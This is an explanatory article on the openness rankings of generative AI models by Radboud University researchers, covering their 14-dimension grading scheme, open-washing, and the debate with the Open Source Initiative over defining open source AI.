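# Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's openness rankings of generative AI

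## Open source, open weights and the first survey of 2023

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse are language scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Since 2023 they have graded AI models marketed as open, checking how much of each model outsiders can get and how well its makers have documented it. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) ranked 40 text generators and 6 image generators, building on a smaller 2023 survey of alternatives to ChatGPT. Many of the models were open only in their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and their developers disclosed little about the training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also warned that the European Union's AI Act, which lightens some duties for open source models, would give companies another reason to claim the label.

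The term "open source" comes from software. Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and a compiler turns it into a form that machines can run. A company that sells only the compiled form keeps its customers from seeing how the program works. Open source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone inspect, use, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, approves the licences that qualify. One of its conditions, as it explains in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, is that a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour.

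Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that for ordinary software, checking the licence was enough. If the code was public and the Open Source Initiative had approved the licence, the software was open source. This test worked because source code contains nearly everything needed to reproduce a program. Anyone with the code and a compiler can rebuild the program, and a programmer who finds a fault can trace it to a line and fix it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, lists similar principles in the institute's interview *The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI* and says that they are hard to apply to AI.

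A language model has no single text that serves as its source code. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, which came out of a workshop organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) ask whether the source should be the training data or the trained model, since the model is what people would modify. Neither fits well. If a document in the training data proves fraudulent, nobody can delete it from the model as they would a line of code, and Basdevant and colleagues see no simple way to remove it short of retraining the model.

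### What a language model is made of

Developers usually build a chatbot in two rounds of training. In the first, they gather a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and use code to filter it and remove duplicates. They then run training code, which adjusts the model's weights until it predicts text well. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a request.

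The second round is instruction tuning. The developers train the base model on example requests with suitable answers, and often on people's ratings comparing its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the ratings to build a reward function, a formula that scores outputs, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The chatbot that people use runs on the resulting weights, called the tuned weights.

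Of these parts, the code is the most like ordinary software. Basdevant and colleagues point out that outsiders can use the training code to train a model on other data and study how different training choices affect the outcome. They can use the data-processing code to judge how the developers filtered the text. But they can't reproduce the same model without the data, and some developers publish only the scripts that run a finished model, which don't show how they trained it.

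Access to the base training data lets researchers look for bias, abuse and copyrighted work. For example, researchers could document the hate speech in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes into many large models, because it is public. Retraining the same model would also require the data, along with the code and an amount of computing that only a handful of large companies and governments can pay for. The instruction-tuning data show how the developers turned a general text predictor into an assistant, which answers human raters preferred, and what the developers did about harmful content.

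The weights are the part that developers release most readily. Anyone who has the base weights can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it (train it further) for another language or task, and study its internal workings. The tuned weights can go straight into a product, and outside auditors can test how the model behaves. Neither set includes a list of the training texts, so auditors cannot check whose work the developers used, whether they had permission, or what their filters removed. Nor can anyone repeat the training to check the developers' account of it.

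In this respect, weights are closer to a compiled program than to source code, although they are far easier to adapt than a compiled program. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. Much of the later dispute is over whether such a model deserves to be called open source.

### Open-washing

Complaints about false claims of openness are older than chatbots. *What is openwashing* (Masson, 2015) traces the word "openwashing" to Michelle Thorne, who in 2009 defined it as "to spin a product or company as open, although it is not". Thorne modelled it on "greenwashing", the practice of presenting a product as kinder to the environment than it is. In 2012 the writer Audrey Watters gave a fuller definition, quoted on Owen Boswarva's website, in which a company appears to embrace open source and open licensing for marketing purposes while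 continuing proprietary practices.

Patrick Masson, who wrote about the problem while working at the OSI, thought it was a side effect of success. Open source software had won over large customers, and vendors who had contributed little to it wanted to benefit from its reputation. He advised buyers to read the licence and look into the community behind the software.

That advice is less useful for AI. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) found in *Open (For Business)* that "open" AI had no agreed definition to check a product against. Companies applied the word to widely different offerings, often more as marketing or aspiration than as technical description, and mixed ideas from open source software with ideas from open science.

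They granted that the most open systems give outsiders transparency, the right to reuse and build on a model, and some means of auditing it. But they argued that a few corporations still hold the resources for building large models from scratch, so even thorough openness does not by itself bring competition or democratic control. They also accused some companies of using talk of openness to strengthen their position against regulation while benefiting from the unpaid work of open source contributors. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, the version published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps the main conclusion that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in the industry.

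Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite Widder and colleagues when they use the term "open-washing", but give it a narrower meaning: a company takes credit for openness without disclosing critical information about how it trained and tuned its model. This charge is more modest than the one about corporate power and much easier to test, because testing it requires only a list of the parts and a search for public evidence on each.

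### The survey of 2023

The two researchers had drawn up such a list in the first half of 2023 with their Radboud colleague Alianda Lopez. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse 2023) began with the risks of depending on closed models, and its chief example was Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. OpenAI had offered Codex as a free, limited trial since 2021. On a Monday in March 2023, it announced that it would end support that Thursday. Because nobody outside the company had the weights, users could not keep a copy running.

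Scientists had already used Codex in their research. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports a search that found 96 computer science papers with the model's name in their abstracts, which is probably an undercount. Other researchers could not repeat those experiments without the exact model. If a replication failed on a newer model, they could not tell whether the original paper was flawed or the change of model was responsible.

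According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that Codex had been a limited trial from the start and was never one of the company's widely available models. After the criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that researchers would keep access. Liesenfeld and colleagues don't mention this, which makes their account somewhat starker than the events. The omission does little to weaken their point, because researchers now had to apply through a form, OpenAI chose whom to admit, and access was for a limited period of unstated length.

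The authors also argued that secrecy lets companies hide exploitative labour practices, privacy problems and doubtful copyright, and they dismissed OpenAI's appeals to safety as a pretext. They acknowledged that academic research was not a model of openness either, citing an earlier study of 400 AI papers by Gundersen and Kjensmo. It found that 8% of the papers shared source code and about a third shared test data. Only one shared its training, validation and test data along with its results.

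For their own survey, they searched academic databases and code repositories for text generators built like ChatGPT, with instruction tuning on top of a large language model. They left out systems as closed as ChatGPT, such as Google's Bard, and products that merely passed requests on to an OpenAI model, such as Microsoft's Bing. Small and unfinished projects were eligible if they were open, sufficiently documented and under an open source licence. At least 15 projects had appeared in the previous six months.

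They graded each project on 13 features in three groups:

- **Availability:** the source code, the base training data, the base weights, the instruction-tuning data and the tuned weights.
- **Documentation:** the licence, the documentation of the code, the description of the architecture, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), a peer-reviewed paper, and a datasheet, a standard document describing the training data.
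- **Access methods:** whether users can install the system as a software package, and whether they can reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

Each feature received a grade of open, partial or closed. Licensing counted as open only if a true open source licence covered the whole system. A more restrictive licence, or one that covered only some parts, counted as partial, and an unclear legal situation counted as closed.

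The two projects at the top of the list were both backed by larger organisations. BLOOMZ came from the BigScience Workshop, an international research collaboration supported by the company Hugging Face. Its base model, BLOOM, was trained on almost 500 datasets, all of them listed, with text in 46 human languages and code in 13 programming languages. Open Assistant came from the non-profit LAION, which asked volunteers to write and rate conversations and published them as instruction-tuning data. Many of the other projects were small, consisting of little more than source code built around someone else's model, and several were less open than they first seemed.

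Small teams often could not be fully open. A team that tunes an existing base model can publish all its own code and data and still not know what the base model was trained on. Meta, for instance, described the data behind its LLaMA models only as "publicly available". Liesenfeld and colleagues found that many of the projects inherited undocumented data, often scraped from the web and of doubtful legality.

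Instruction-tuning data were even scarcer, with at best half of the projects sharing them. The survey emphasised this gap because human raters do much of their work at the instruction-tuning stage, which also gives chatbots their conversational manner. The data are expensive to make, so small groups struggle to compete without access to them. Outsiders also need the data to study what the raters taught the model.

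Some developers avoided the expense by having a model produce the data. The makers of Baize, one such dataset, took questions that people had posted online and had ChatGPT hold conversations with itself about them. Models tuned on such data learn from human feedback only indirectly, through the work that went into ChatGPT, and the survey's authors called the consequences unknown. The practice also caused legal complications. The Baize team allowed its data to be used only for research, but the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used it in its Falcon models and advertised them as ready for commercial use. Falcon's own licence did not mention the restriction.

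None of the 15 projects had a peer-reviewed paper, and only a handful had a scientific write-up at all. The survey attributed this to a corporate habit of "release by blog post". That is fair for some of the projects, but timing also contributed, since peer review commonly takes months and these projects were at most about six months old. A peer-reviewed paper on the tuning of BLOOMZ did appear in 2023. The findings on data are more reliable, because a team can publish its dataset on the day it releases the model.

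All 15 were nonetheless significantly more open than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched with a blog post and no technical documentation. "It's good to see so many open alternatives emerging," Liesenfeld said in Radboud University's *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise*.

Liesenfeld and colleagues put their table of chatbots on a public website in July 2023 and kept it updated, since a printed version would have been out of date within weeks. They stored the entries in a public repository and invited anyone to correct a grade or add a model, subject to review. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) call the table the first global openness index for instruction-tuned language models, and it soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers.

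Meta released Llama 2 that same month and announced it as open source. In a talk for the OSI, titled *Opening up ChatGPT* like the survey, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared it with BLOOMZ to show how the grading worked. BLOOMZ was their "paragon of openness", and Llama 2 ranked as the least open of all the website's models that were presented as open.

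## The 2024 study: how 46 systems were graded and what it found

A year after the first survey, large companies were releasing models that they called open, and there were many more candidates than the original 15. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse presented their second study in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They searched the web for text generators whose makers advertised them as "open source" or "open" and chose 40. They added six text-to-image generators and also graded two closed systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E, for comparison. A web search favours well-publicised systems, so the study's fractions describe the models they found and not the whole market.

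The two researchers used only evidence that the makers had published. This suits a study of disclosure, since an outsider's guess about a training dataset is not disclosure by the maker. It also meant that graders could check how much detail a document gave, but not whether the details were true.

Anyone could propose a grade, as with the 2023 table, but an expert had to review it. Contributors backed each grade with evidence, usually a link to official documentation, a preprint or source code.

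### The 14 dimensions

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse kept the three groups of the 2023 survey but moved licensing from documentation to access. They also added model cards, which are standard documents that summarise a model's design, training and evaluation.

| Group | Dimension | What earns an open grade |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Code | Anyone can inspect all the code for processing data and training the model |
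| | Base model data | Anyone can inspect all the training datasets |
| | Base model weights | The maker shares the weights and opens the training procedure to inspection |
| | Instruction-tuning data | Anyone can inspect all the datasets |
| | Instruction-tuned weights | Anyone can inspect the final weights |
| Documentation | Code | Comprehensive documentation covers every component |
| | Architecture | The maker fully documents the system's design and training setup |
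| | Preprint | Archived preprints cover all parts of the system |
| | Peer-reviewed paper | Reviewed papers cover data, training and tuning |
| | Model card | The card gives comprehensive detail |
| | Datasheet | The sheet fully describes how the maker collected and selected the data |
| Access and licensing | Package | Users can install a versioned release from a public software index |
| | API | Anyone can use it without restriction |
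| | Licence | An OSI-approved licence or a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) covers the whole system |

A closed grade means that the developer offers nothing that meets the criterion, and partial covers everything between open and closed. A paid API is partial, and so is a preprint that describes only some of the system. A developer that shares one of its ten training datasets therefore gets the same half point as a developer that shares nine.

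Most image generators have no instruction-tuning stage, so the study replaced the two dimensions that covered it with watermarking and prompt moderation. Watermarking adds hidden marks that let software recognise a picture as synthetic. Prompt moderation blocks certain requests, usually by checking them against lists of words. Both grades measure disclosure rather than safety, so a developer that plainly states that its pictures carry no watermark gets an open grade, while one that watermarks every picture without saying so gets a closed grade.

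### BLOOMZ and Llama 2

Like the OSI talk, the study used BLOOMZ and Llama 2 to demonstrate the grading. BigScience published the code for training, tuning and running BLOOMZ, while Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2. BigScience also documented its base training data in detail. Meta's preprint described "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", with none from Meta's own products. For instruction tuning, BigScience used xP3, a documented public collection of prompts in many languages. Meta reported using more than a million human judgements between pairs of outputs but did not release them. Both organisations released weights, but Meta required users to fill in a consent form first.

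The documentation differed just as much. Several papers describe BLOOMZ's architecture, and the peer-reviewed ones include an estimate of the carbon footprint of training its base model. Llama 2 had one preprint and a model card with minimal detail, but no datasheet and no known peer-reviewed paper.

The two models were closer on access. Neither came as a versioned package, and the main difference was that Meta put its API behind a sign-up form. Both also restricted use. BigScience released its code under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence, but put the weights under RAIL, which permits reuse but forbids listed harmful uses. Meta wrote its own licence. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), that licence excluded licensees with more than 700 million monthly users and barred everyone from using the model to improve other large language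 models. RAIL requires users to disclose that a text is machine-generated. Meta's licence only forbids them to present it as human work, so it may well allow them to say nothing about its origin.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that only BLOOMZ had a substantial claim to be open source. *How Open Are Open Models?*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that neither Llama 2 nor Llama 3 received a single open grade. Meta did share the models' weights, but the study graded even those as only partly open.

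### From grades to scores

To rank the systems, the researchers counted an open grade as 1, a partial grade as 0.5 and a closed grade as 0, and added up the results. The maximum is 14. Gibney (2024), in *Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open*, a news article in *Nature*, printed the grades of six models on five of the dimensions, which are enough to follow the arithmetic:

| Model | Code | Base data | Base weights | Preprint | API | Sum |
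|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (BigScience) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct (Mistral AI) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Orca 2 (Microsoft) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct (Google) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The paper's main argument against judging openness by a single feature is that the result depends on which feature is chosen. Mistral 7B ties with BLOOMZ on weights but scores zero on training data, the same as Llama 3. Almost half of the text generators in the study would look open if available weights were enough, but only a handful would pass if the test were open instruction tuning. A company that can choose the test will choose the easiest one, and the researchers expected lobbyists to argue for it.

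Adding up the grades reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mistral's unrestricted API earns a point that offsets its closed training data, and a reader who sees only the total of 3 cannot tell. Gemma and Llama 3 both score 1, Gemma because Google shared some code and Llama 3 because Meta offered a restricted API. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledged that every such reduction loses information. They also sketched a version with bands, like the EU's energy labels for appliances, and a simple division into open and closed, which they called a gross oversimplification. For anyone with a particular use in mind, the full row of grades is more useful than the total.

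### Results in mid-2024

OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had the highest total score across the 14 dimensions. It had 12 open grades and one partial, for a score of 12.5. It lost a full point for lacking a peer-reviewed paper and half a point on its API. AmberChat, from the LLM360 project, and BLOOMZ were also near the top, and BLOOMZ was the only text generator with open grades for all its documentation.

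Models from the large commercial developers (Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral) were in the lower ranks, along with many of the models that others had built on them. For roughly the bottom third of the 40, developers shared little besides the weights, and some of these models were barely more open than ChatGPT. This was not apparent from the advertising. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute had promoted a Falcon model as the "top-ranked open-source AI model", but Falcon-40B-Instruct received two open and five partial grades, or 4.5 points out of 14.

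The researchers were most concerned about training data. Most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their datasets. Information about instruction tuning was also scarce, and the technical reports that existed focused on performance, with little detail about how the developers had built the system.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse connected these gaps to "release by blogpost", a practice they had already criticised in 2023. A company announces a model on its website, calls it open and adds a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of rivals. The table looks like one in a scientific paper, but the company chooses the tests and rivals, and no reviewer has examined the results. The researchers called the practice "little more than pseudoscience". That is too strong for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the benchmarks again. But outsiders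 can't check whether the test questions were in the training data. In Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Dingemanse gave the example of the bar exam, which is much less impressive to pass if the system in effect took it with the book open.

Stable Diffusion ranked well ahead of the other five image generators. The system, made by Stability AI, Runway and a research group at LMU Munich, earned open grades on every criterion for availability and documentation and fell short only on access. Some of the other systems were adaptations of Stable Diffusion, so the six entries represent fewer than six independent efforts.

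Openness also exposed Stable Diffusion to criticism. Researchers could audit its training datasets, and found legal problems and deeply disturbing content. Nobody outside OpenAI could audit DALL-E in the same way, so the lack of such findings is little evidence that its data is any better. The study suggests that such audits may explain why makers of image generators often chose RAIL, while makers of text generators mostly chose licences such as Apache 2.0 that place no limits on use. Another possible reason is that copyright violations are easier to spot and prosecute in pictures than in text.

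### Weights and graders

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave every dimension the same weight for simplicity and transparency, but they say that other weightings are possible. They suggest that someone who needs to know what a model learned from could count training data more heavily.

Six of the 14 points are for documentation, and two of those six are for academic publications. A preprint and a peer-reviewed paper together earn as much as the base data and the instruction-tuning data together. This favours university groups, which write papers anyway, over a company that puts all its code and data online with a good manual. Overlap between some dimensions partly offsets this. A developer that withholds its code can hardly earn the point for documenting it, and one that hides its data will struggle to produce a full datasheet, so withholding either loses more points than the list suggests.

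Others have weighed the elements differently. *MusGO* (Kalra and Dingemanse, 2025) describes a survey in which music technology researchers considered code, weights and documentation more essential than an API or a package. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* uses a scale from 0 to 3 and averages the scores for the two stages of training data into one.

In the six-model table, removing the API column leaves BLOOMZ and OLMo tied at 4 and Orca 2 and Gemma tied at 1, but Mistral still trails the leaders by two points. With that column included, doubling the weight of base data widens the gap between OLMo and Mistral from 1.5 points to 2.5. The division between the few thoroughly open systems and the rest holds up well under these changes, though the exact order of systems with similar scores can shift.

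Neighbouring ranks also depend on the graders, and the paper does not report how often two people working separately would give the same grade. At least one published grade does not fit the written rule. An open grade for base weights required an open training procedure. Mistral 7B received one even though its data was closed and only some of its code was available. In 2025 the team launched a successor, the European Open Source AI Index. The rules in its *main-database* no longer mention the training procedure, so the graders had probably been looking at the weights alone. Every grade links to its evidence, so readers can find such mismatches themselves.

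### The changing licence rule

The criterion for licences has changed twice. In 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues reserved the open grade for true open source licences. They did not mention RAIL by name, but it would have counted as partial because it restricts use.

The 2024 study treated RAIL licences the same as OSI-approved ones. According to its appendix, an OSI licence may suit systems in the lowest risk category under laws such as the EU AI Act, and RAIL may suit the rest. This is defensible if the aim is responsible release, but it stretches the term "open source", since the OSI does not accept limits on fields of use. Kluwer Copyright Blog also classes RAIL licences as restrictive.

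Dingemanse accepted much of this objection in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum. He didn't mind if BLOOMZ failed to count as open by the OSI's standard. He argued that the licence on its weights mainly limits the freedom to use the model for any purpose. He thought users lost more with Mistral's model, because its weights came under Apache 2.0 but without the data and code behind them, so users could not properly study the model or build on it, which open source is also supposed to allow.

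Since 2025, a system has received full credit for licensing only if everything, including data sources and training code, has an OSI-approved licence. A system whose weights alone have such a licence now counts as partial. This closes a gap in the 2024 rule, under which a developer could release very little and still score well on licensing. Under the written rules, BLOOMZ went from half a point to a full point and back, although its licences stayed the same. Scores from different years are therefore not strictly comparable, though half a point out of 14 is a small difference.

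### Judging the training data

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse considered full disclosure of data key to meaningful openness, but they trusted their own grades least in this area. They wrote that even the most open developers in the survey described their data instead of sharing it directly, sometimes because licences prevented them, but the grading rule reserved the open grade for datasets that anyone can inspect. The descriptions often gave little detail on how the developers had cleaned the data and used it in training. Some datasets were enormous and combined many sources, and some developers trained in stages or on material from their own users. This made the data still harder to trace, and the researchers acknowledged that they were "only scraping the surface".

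Blankvoort (2026) has since explained in *Assessing data transparency* that the index accepts any one of four kinds of disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A list of sources may satisfy an author who wants to know whether a developer used their book, but an engineer could not retrain the model from it. Blankvoort therefore advises people who rely on "open-data" models to check for themselves.

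Some data should not be public. Publishing a dataset that may contain images of child sexual abuse before anyone has examined it would do harm, so Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recommend that such data be assessed privately. They do not accept this as a general excuse for secrecy, especially from companies that advertise their products as open source.

### Motives and trends

The grades are good evidence that developers withheld information, but weaker evidence of why. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe the vague accounts of training data as "obviously designed to evade legal scrutiny", and the university accused companies in its announcement of strategically co-opting the word "open". Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive, since a developer that lists copyrighted books among its training data gives their publishers evidence. But Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also mention other reasons for withholding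 information, including commercial risk and the serious effort that good documentation takes. They did not interview the companies, and public documents alone are not enough to distinguish these motives.

Their claim about the trend has a similar weakness. They wrote that Meta and Mistral had "dragged the average level of openness down" because their weights were so widespread. To show a fall, they would have needed comparable scores from at least two dates, but the 2023 survey covered far fewer systems and used a different set of features. A new weights-only model also lowers the average without making any existing model less open, and OLMo, the top-ranked system, appeared only in 2024. They also observed that some small developers had stopped building their own models and were adapting Meta's or Mistral's, inheriting their undocumented data. That would be a more direct sign of harm, but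 they do not report how many developers had done so.

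## Reactions since June 2024 and the index that followed

*Nature* brought the study to a wider audience on 19 June 2024, in the news article that printed the grades of six models. Gibney quoted two outside experts who approved of the study. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who advises the Mozilla Foundation, said the study cut through "a lot of the hype and fluff". Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, a London non-profit that promotes open technology, called the sliding scale useful and practical.

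The companies' replies were mostly about wording. Google said it was "precise about the language" and called its Gemma model "open" rather than "open source", saying that existing open source concepts can't always be applied directly to AI. Microsoft said it tried to be as precise as possible about what it made available. Meta, which marketed its Llama models as open source, did not respond. Google's distinction is real, but the study covered models advertised under either term, and its main criticism concerned missing information. In the replies that Gibney quoted, neither Google nor Microsoft disputed a grade or explained why it withheld its training data.

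The article also wrongly said that outsiders can use open-weight models but "cannot inspect or customize them". Outsiders often customise them. The database that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld now run includes more than 20 systems that other developers built on weights from Meta or Mistral, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu, made from Llama 3.1, and Hugging Face's Zephyr, made from a Mistral model. Outsiders can also study the weights, though not the data behind them.

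### A scale or a threshold

The dispute with the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was more fundamental. In 2024 the OSI was drafting a definition of open source AI, partly in public on its web forum. Julia Ferraioli had started a discussion on the forum titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, and Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, invited Dingemanse to present the new study there.

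Dingemanse objected to a yes-or-no definition because it would form "a single pressure point that will be targeted by corporate lobbies". He thought a score built from many elements would be harder to capture. He also agreed with Ferraioli about data, arguing that openness lagged furthest there and that a definition that was vague about it risked being ineffective.

Maffulli had already written in the same discussion that the definition "must be binary", like the one for software, and that people who wanted levels could use other organisations' schemes. Another defender of the OSI's position went further, telling Dingemanse that grading openness helped open-washers. The defender said companies had argued for 26 years that openness came in degrees and that every degree counted as open source, and gave Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the 2000s as an early example. The defender also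 asked the researchers to add a column to their table showing whether each system met the OSI's definition.

The table lets customers check what a company means by "partly open". A company with 5 points out of 14 can advertise itself that way, but it could do so without the table. The argument for a threshold is stronger where someone has to make a decision. In the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), its policy analyst Jordan Maris points out that governments are writing special provisions for open source into their AI laws, and a legal exemption either applies or doesn't. In the same report, Maffulli calls open source a gate, which Linux and BSD both pass through despite their very different licences.

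Brock said in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that defining open source AI at all was a mistake, because the market would keep changing. She was speaking for herself and not for OpenUK.

A scale that describes a model and a threshold that sorts models for a purpose are easier to combine than the argument on the forum suggests. The extra column would have put both in one table. The OSI's threshold also covers several components, so it is not the licence-only test that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised.

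### What the definition requires about data

The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights and the code used to prepare the data and train the system, all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also supply "data information", which a draft quoted in *Initial Report on Definition Validation* explained as enough detail for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system with the same or similar data. In *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OpenForum Europe, a Brussels group that campaigns for open technology, called the approach sensible and the level of detail good enough for most current systems.

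What developers owe depends on the legal status of the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four classes:

- **Open data**, which anyone may copy, change and pass on. The developer must share it.
- **Public data**, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must say in full where to find it.
- **Obtainable data**, which others can get, possibly for a fee. Again the developer must say where.
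- **Unshareable data**, such as medical records. The developer must describe it in enough detail that, for instance, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

The OSI had legal reasons for allowing the last class. Patients may agree to let a developer train on their records without agreeing to publication. EU copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but gives them no right to redistribute those works. A work can also be free to copy in one country and protected in another. The OSI argued that requiring every dataset to be public would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

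Its supporters also questioned whether training data is the equivalent of source code. One of them wrote that Debian, a version of Linux, rebuilds its software packages to check them, but nobody retrains OLMo from scratch for that purpose. Retraining is expensive and doesn't produce an identical model. People who want to change a model usually start from its weights.

That answer is good on modifying a model but weaker on studying it, because fine-tuning doesn't reveal what the original training data contained. The OSI itself says that training data is important for studying a system. Ferraioli responded to the legal argument by saying that the definition should capture what open source AI means in spirit. Working backwards from the law, which varies by country and changes over time, would make the definition brittle.

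The weakest part of the rule is that each developer decides which of its own data is unshareable and how much description is enough. The OSI has said that it will approve only legal documents and will not review individual systems, whereas Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's team does review them. However, the team's index gives an open grade for data to a developer that provides only a list of sources, which is less than the OSI's written rule requires. The two researchers also accept that some data should stay private. Their disagreement with the OSI over data is therefore narrower than the exchange on the forum makes it seem.

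### How the OSI tested its definition

In its report on the drafting process, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) says that volunteers tried the draft on 13 systems in the spring of 2024. Most could not finish because they could not find the documentation they needed. Their difficulty supports the complaint in the 2024 study about missing documentation, and it was also why the OSI decided against certifying individual systems.

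The results it did collect can be compared with the latest version of the European Open Source AI Index, which succeeded the 2024 ranking and lists 123 systems. Where the index covers a different release from the one the volunteers checked, the table gives the index's release.

| Model | OSI volunteers, 2024 | Place in the index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Passed | 4 (OLMo 3) |
| Amber | Passed | 7 |
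| Pythia | Passed | 8 |
| T5 | Passed | 21 |
| CrystalCoder | Passed | 111 (listed as Crystal) |
| BLOOM | Would pass with a new licence | 3 (BLOOMZ) |
| Falcon | Would pass with a new licence | 84 (Falcon-H1) |
| Phi-2 | Failed | 47 (Phi-4) |
| Llama 2 | Failed | 103 |
| Grok | Failed | 122 (Grok 2) |

The two methods mostly agree on which systems are clearly open and which are clearly not, but Falcon and CrystalCoder are exceptions. The OSI's volunteers thought Falcon needed only a different licence, but Falcon-40B-Instruct scored 4.5 out of 14 in the 2024 study. The OSI's result for CrystalCoder deserves less trust because LLM360, the project behind the model, certified its own work.

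The agreement is also less impressive because the OSI used known models to settle its criteria. It drew an arbitrary line between required and optional components, then checked which models qualified. It wanted to include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. Those models therefore can't independently confirm the criteria.

The process also gives some evidence on Dingemanse's warning about lobbying. Two of the eight volunteers who analysed Llama 2 worked for Meta, and both took part in the later review. Llama 2 still failed, so whatever influence they had was not enough to get it approved. But the requirement on training data, which would have burdened large developers most, ended up softer. The OSI attributes this to the volunteers' votes and to the legal obstacles. Its own list of complaints includes the charges that the selection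 of volunteers was biased and that voting was the wrong method.

FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that Brock still rejected the definition a year later, as did Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source for software. The main complaints were that it did not require open training data and that applying the term "open source" to AI at all would dilute the term. Companies kept calling models open source when only the weights were open. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists a second *Nature* article, from March 2025, that urged scientists to resist this practice, so the OSI and its critics at Radboud largely agree on this point.

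Version 1.0 of the definition is still in place despite several plans to revise it. The OSI originally intended a committee to suggest changes every quarter. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) advertised a conference session on recommendations to the OSI's board for an updated version. In October 2026 the OSI was still gathering opinions. According to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), it scheduled small discussions in Raleigh and Barcelona about the definition's future, under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. The OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026), posted on 1 December, still links to version 1.0 as the definition.

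### Released parts and real use

*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) distinguishes the properties of a release, such as its licence and documentation, from the actions it makes possible and the effects people hope for, such as autonomy. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse grade properties, while the OSI defines openness by the actions of using, studying, modifying and sharing. Neither checks whether people can carry out those actions. A licence to modify a model is of little use to most people if the model is so large that they cannot afford the computing power to fine-tune it.

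Paris and Rismani illustrate this with an invented case. An organisation releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code, training data and documentation, under a licence that allows everything. The model would do very well on the Radboud scale. But the dialect's speakers may lack the money or skills to adapt it, or may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to. Someone else may own the dataset and keep later versions closed. Local institutions may get the model working but be unable to maintain it without the organisation's help. Paris and Rismani borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system in use, and argue that openness needs to be assessed for particular users over time.

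This is a sound warning against reading a high score as proof of benefit, but it is less useful as a replacement for the score. The case is fictional, and the paper offers no method for grading real releases. A model would also need a separate assessment for each group of users, and the result would depend on things its developer doesn't control, such as the price of chips. Checking whether a company has told the truth about its product still requires the list of parts.

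*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report funded by the Asian Development Bank, raises the same worry. Its foreword notes that a system under an open licence can stay out of reach for most people because the data, computing and expertise are elsewhere. Even so, the report recommends the Model Openness Framework, a scheme based on released components.

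*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024), which the Linux Foundation supports, sorts models into three tiers according to which components the developer has released under open licences, rather than adding up points. A developer has to release everything that a tier requires, so generous API access cannot make up for hidden training data, as it did in Mistral 7B's total. The drawback is that a model missing one required component lands in the same tier as a model missing several. The framework is related to the OSI's definition, because the OSI's volunteers voted on a list of components taken from an early version of it.

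### The European Open Source AI Index

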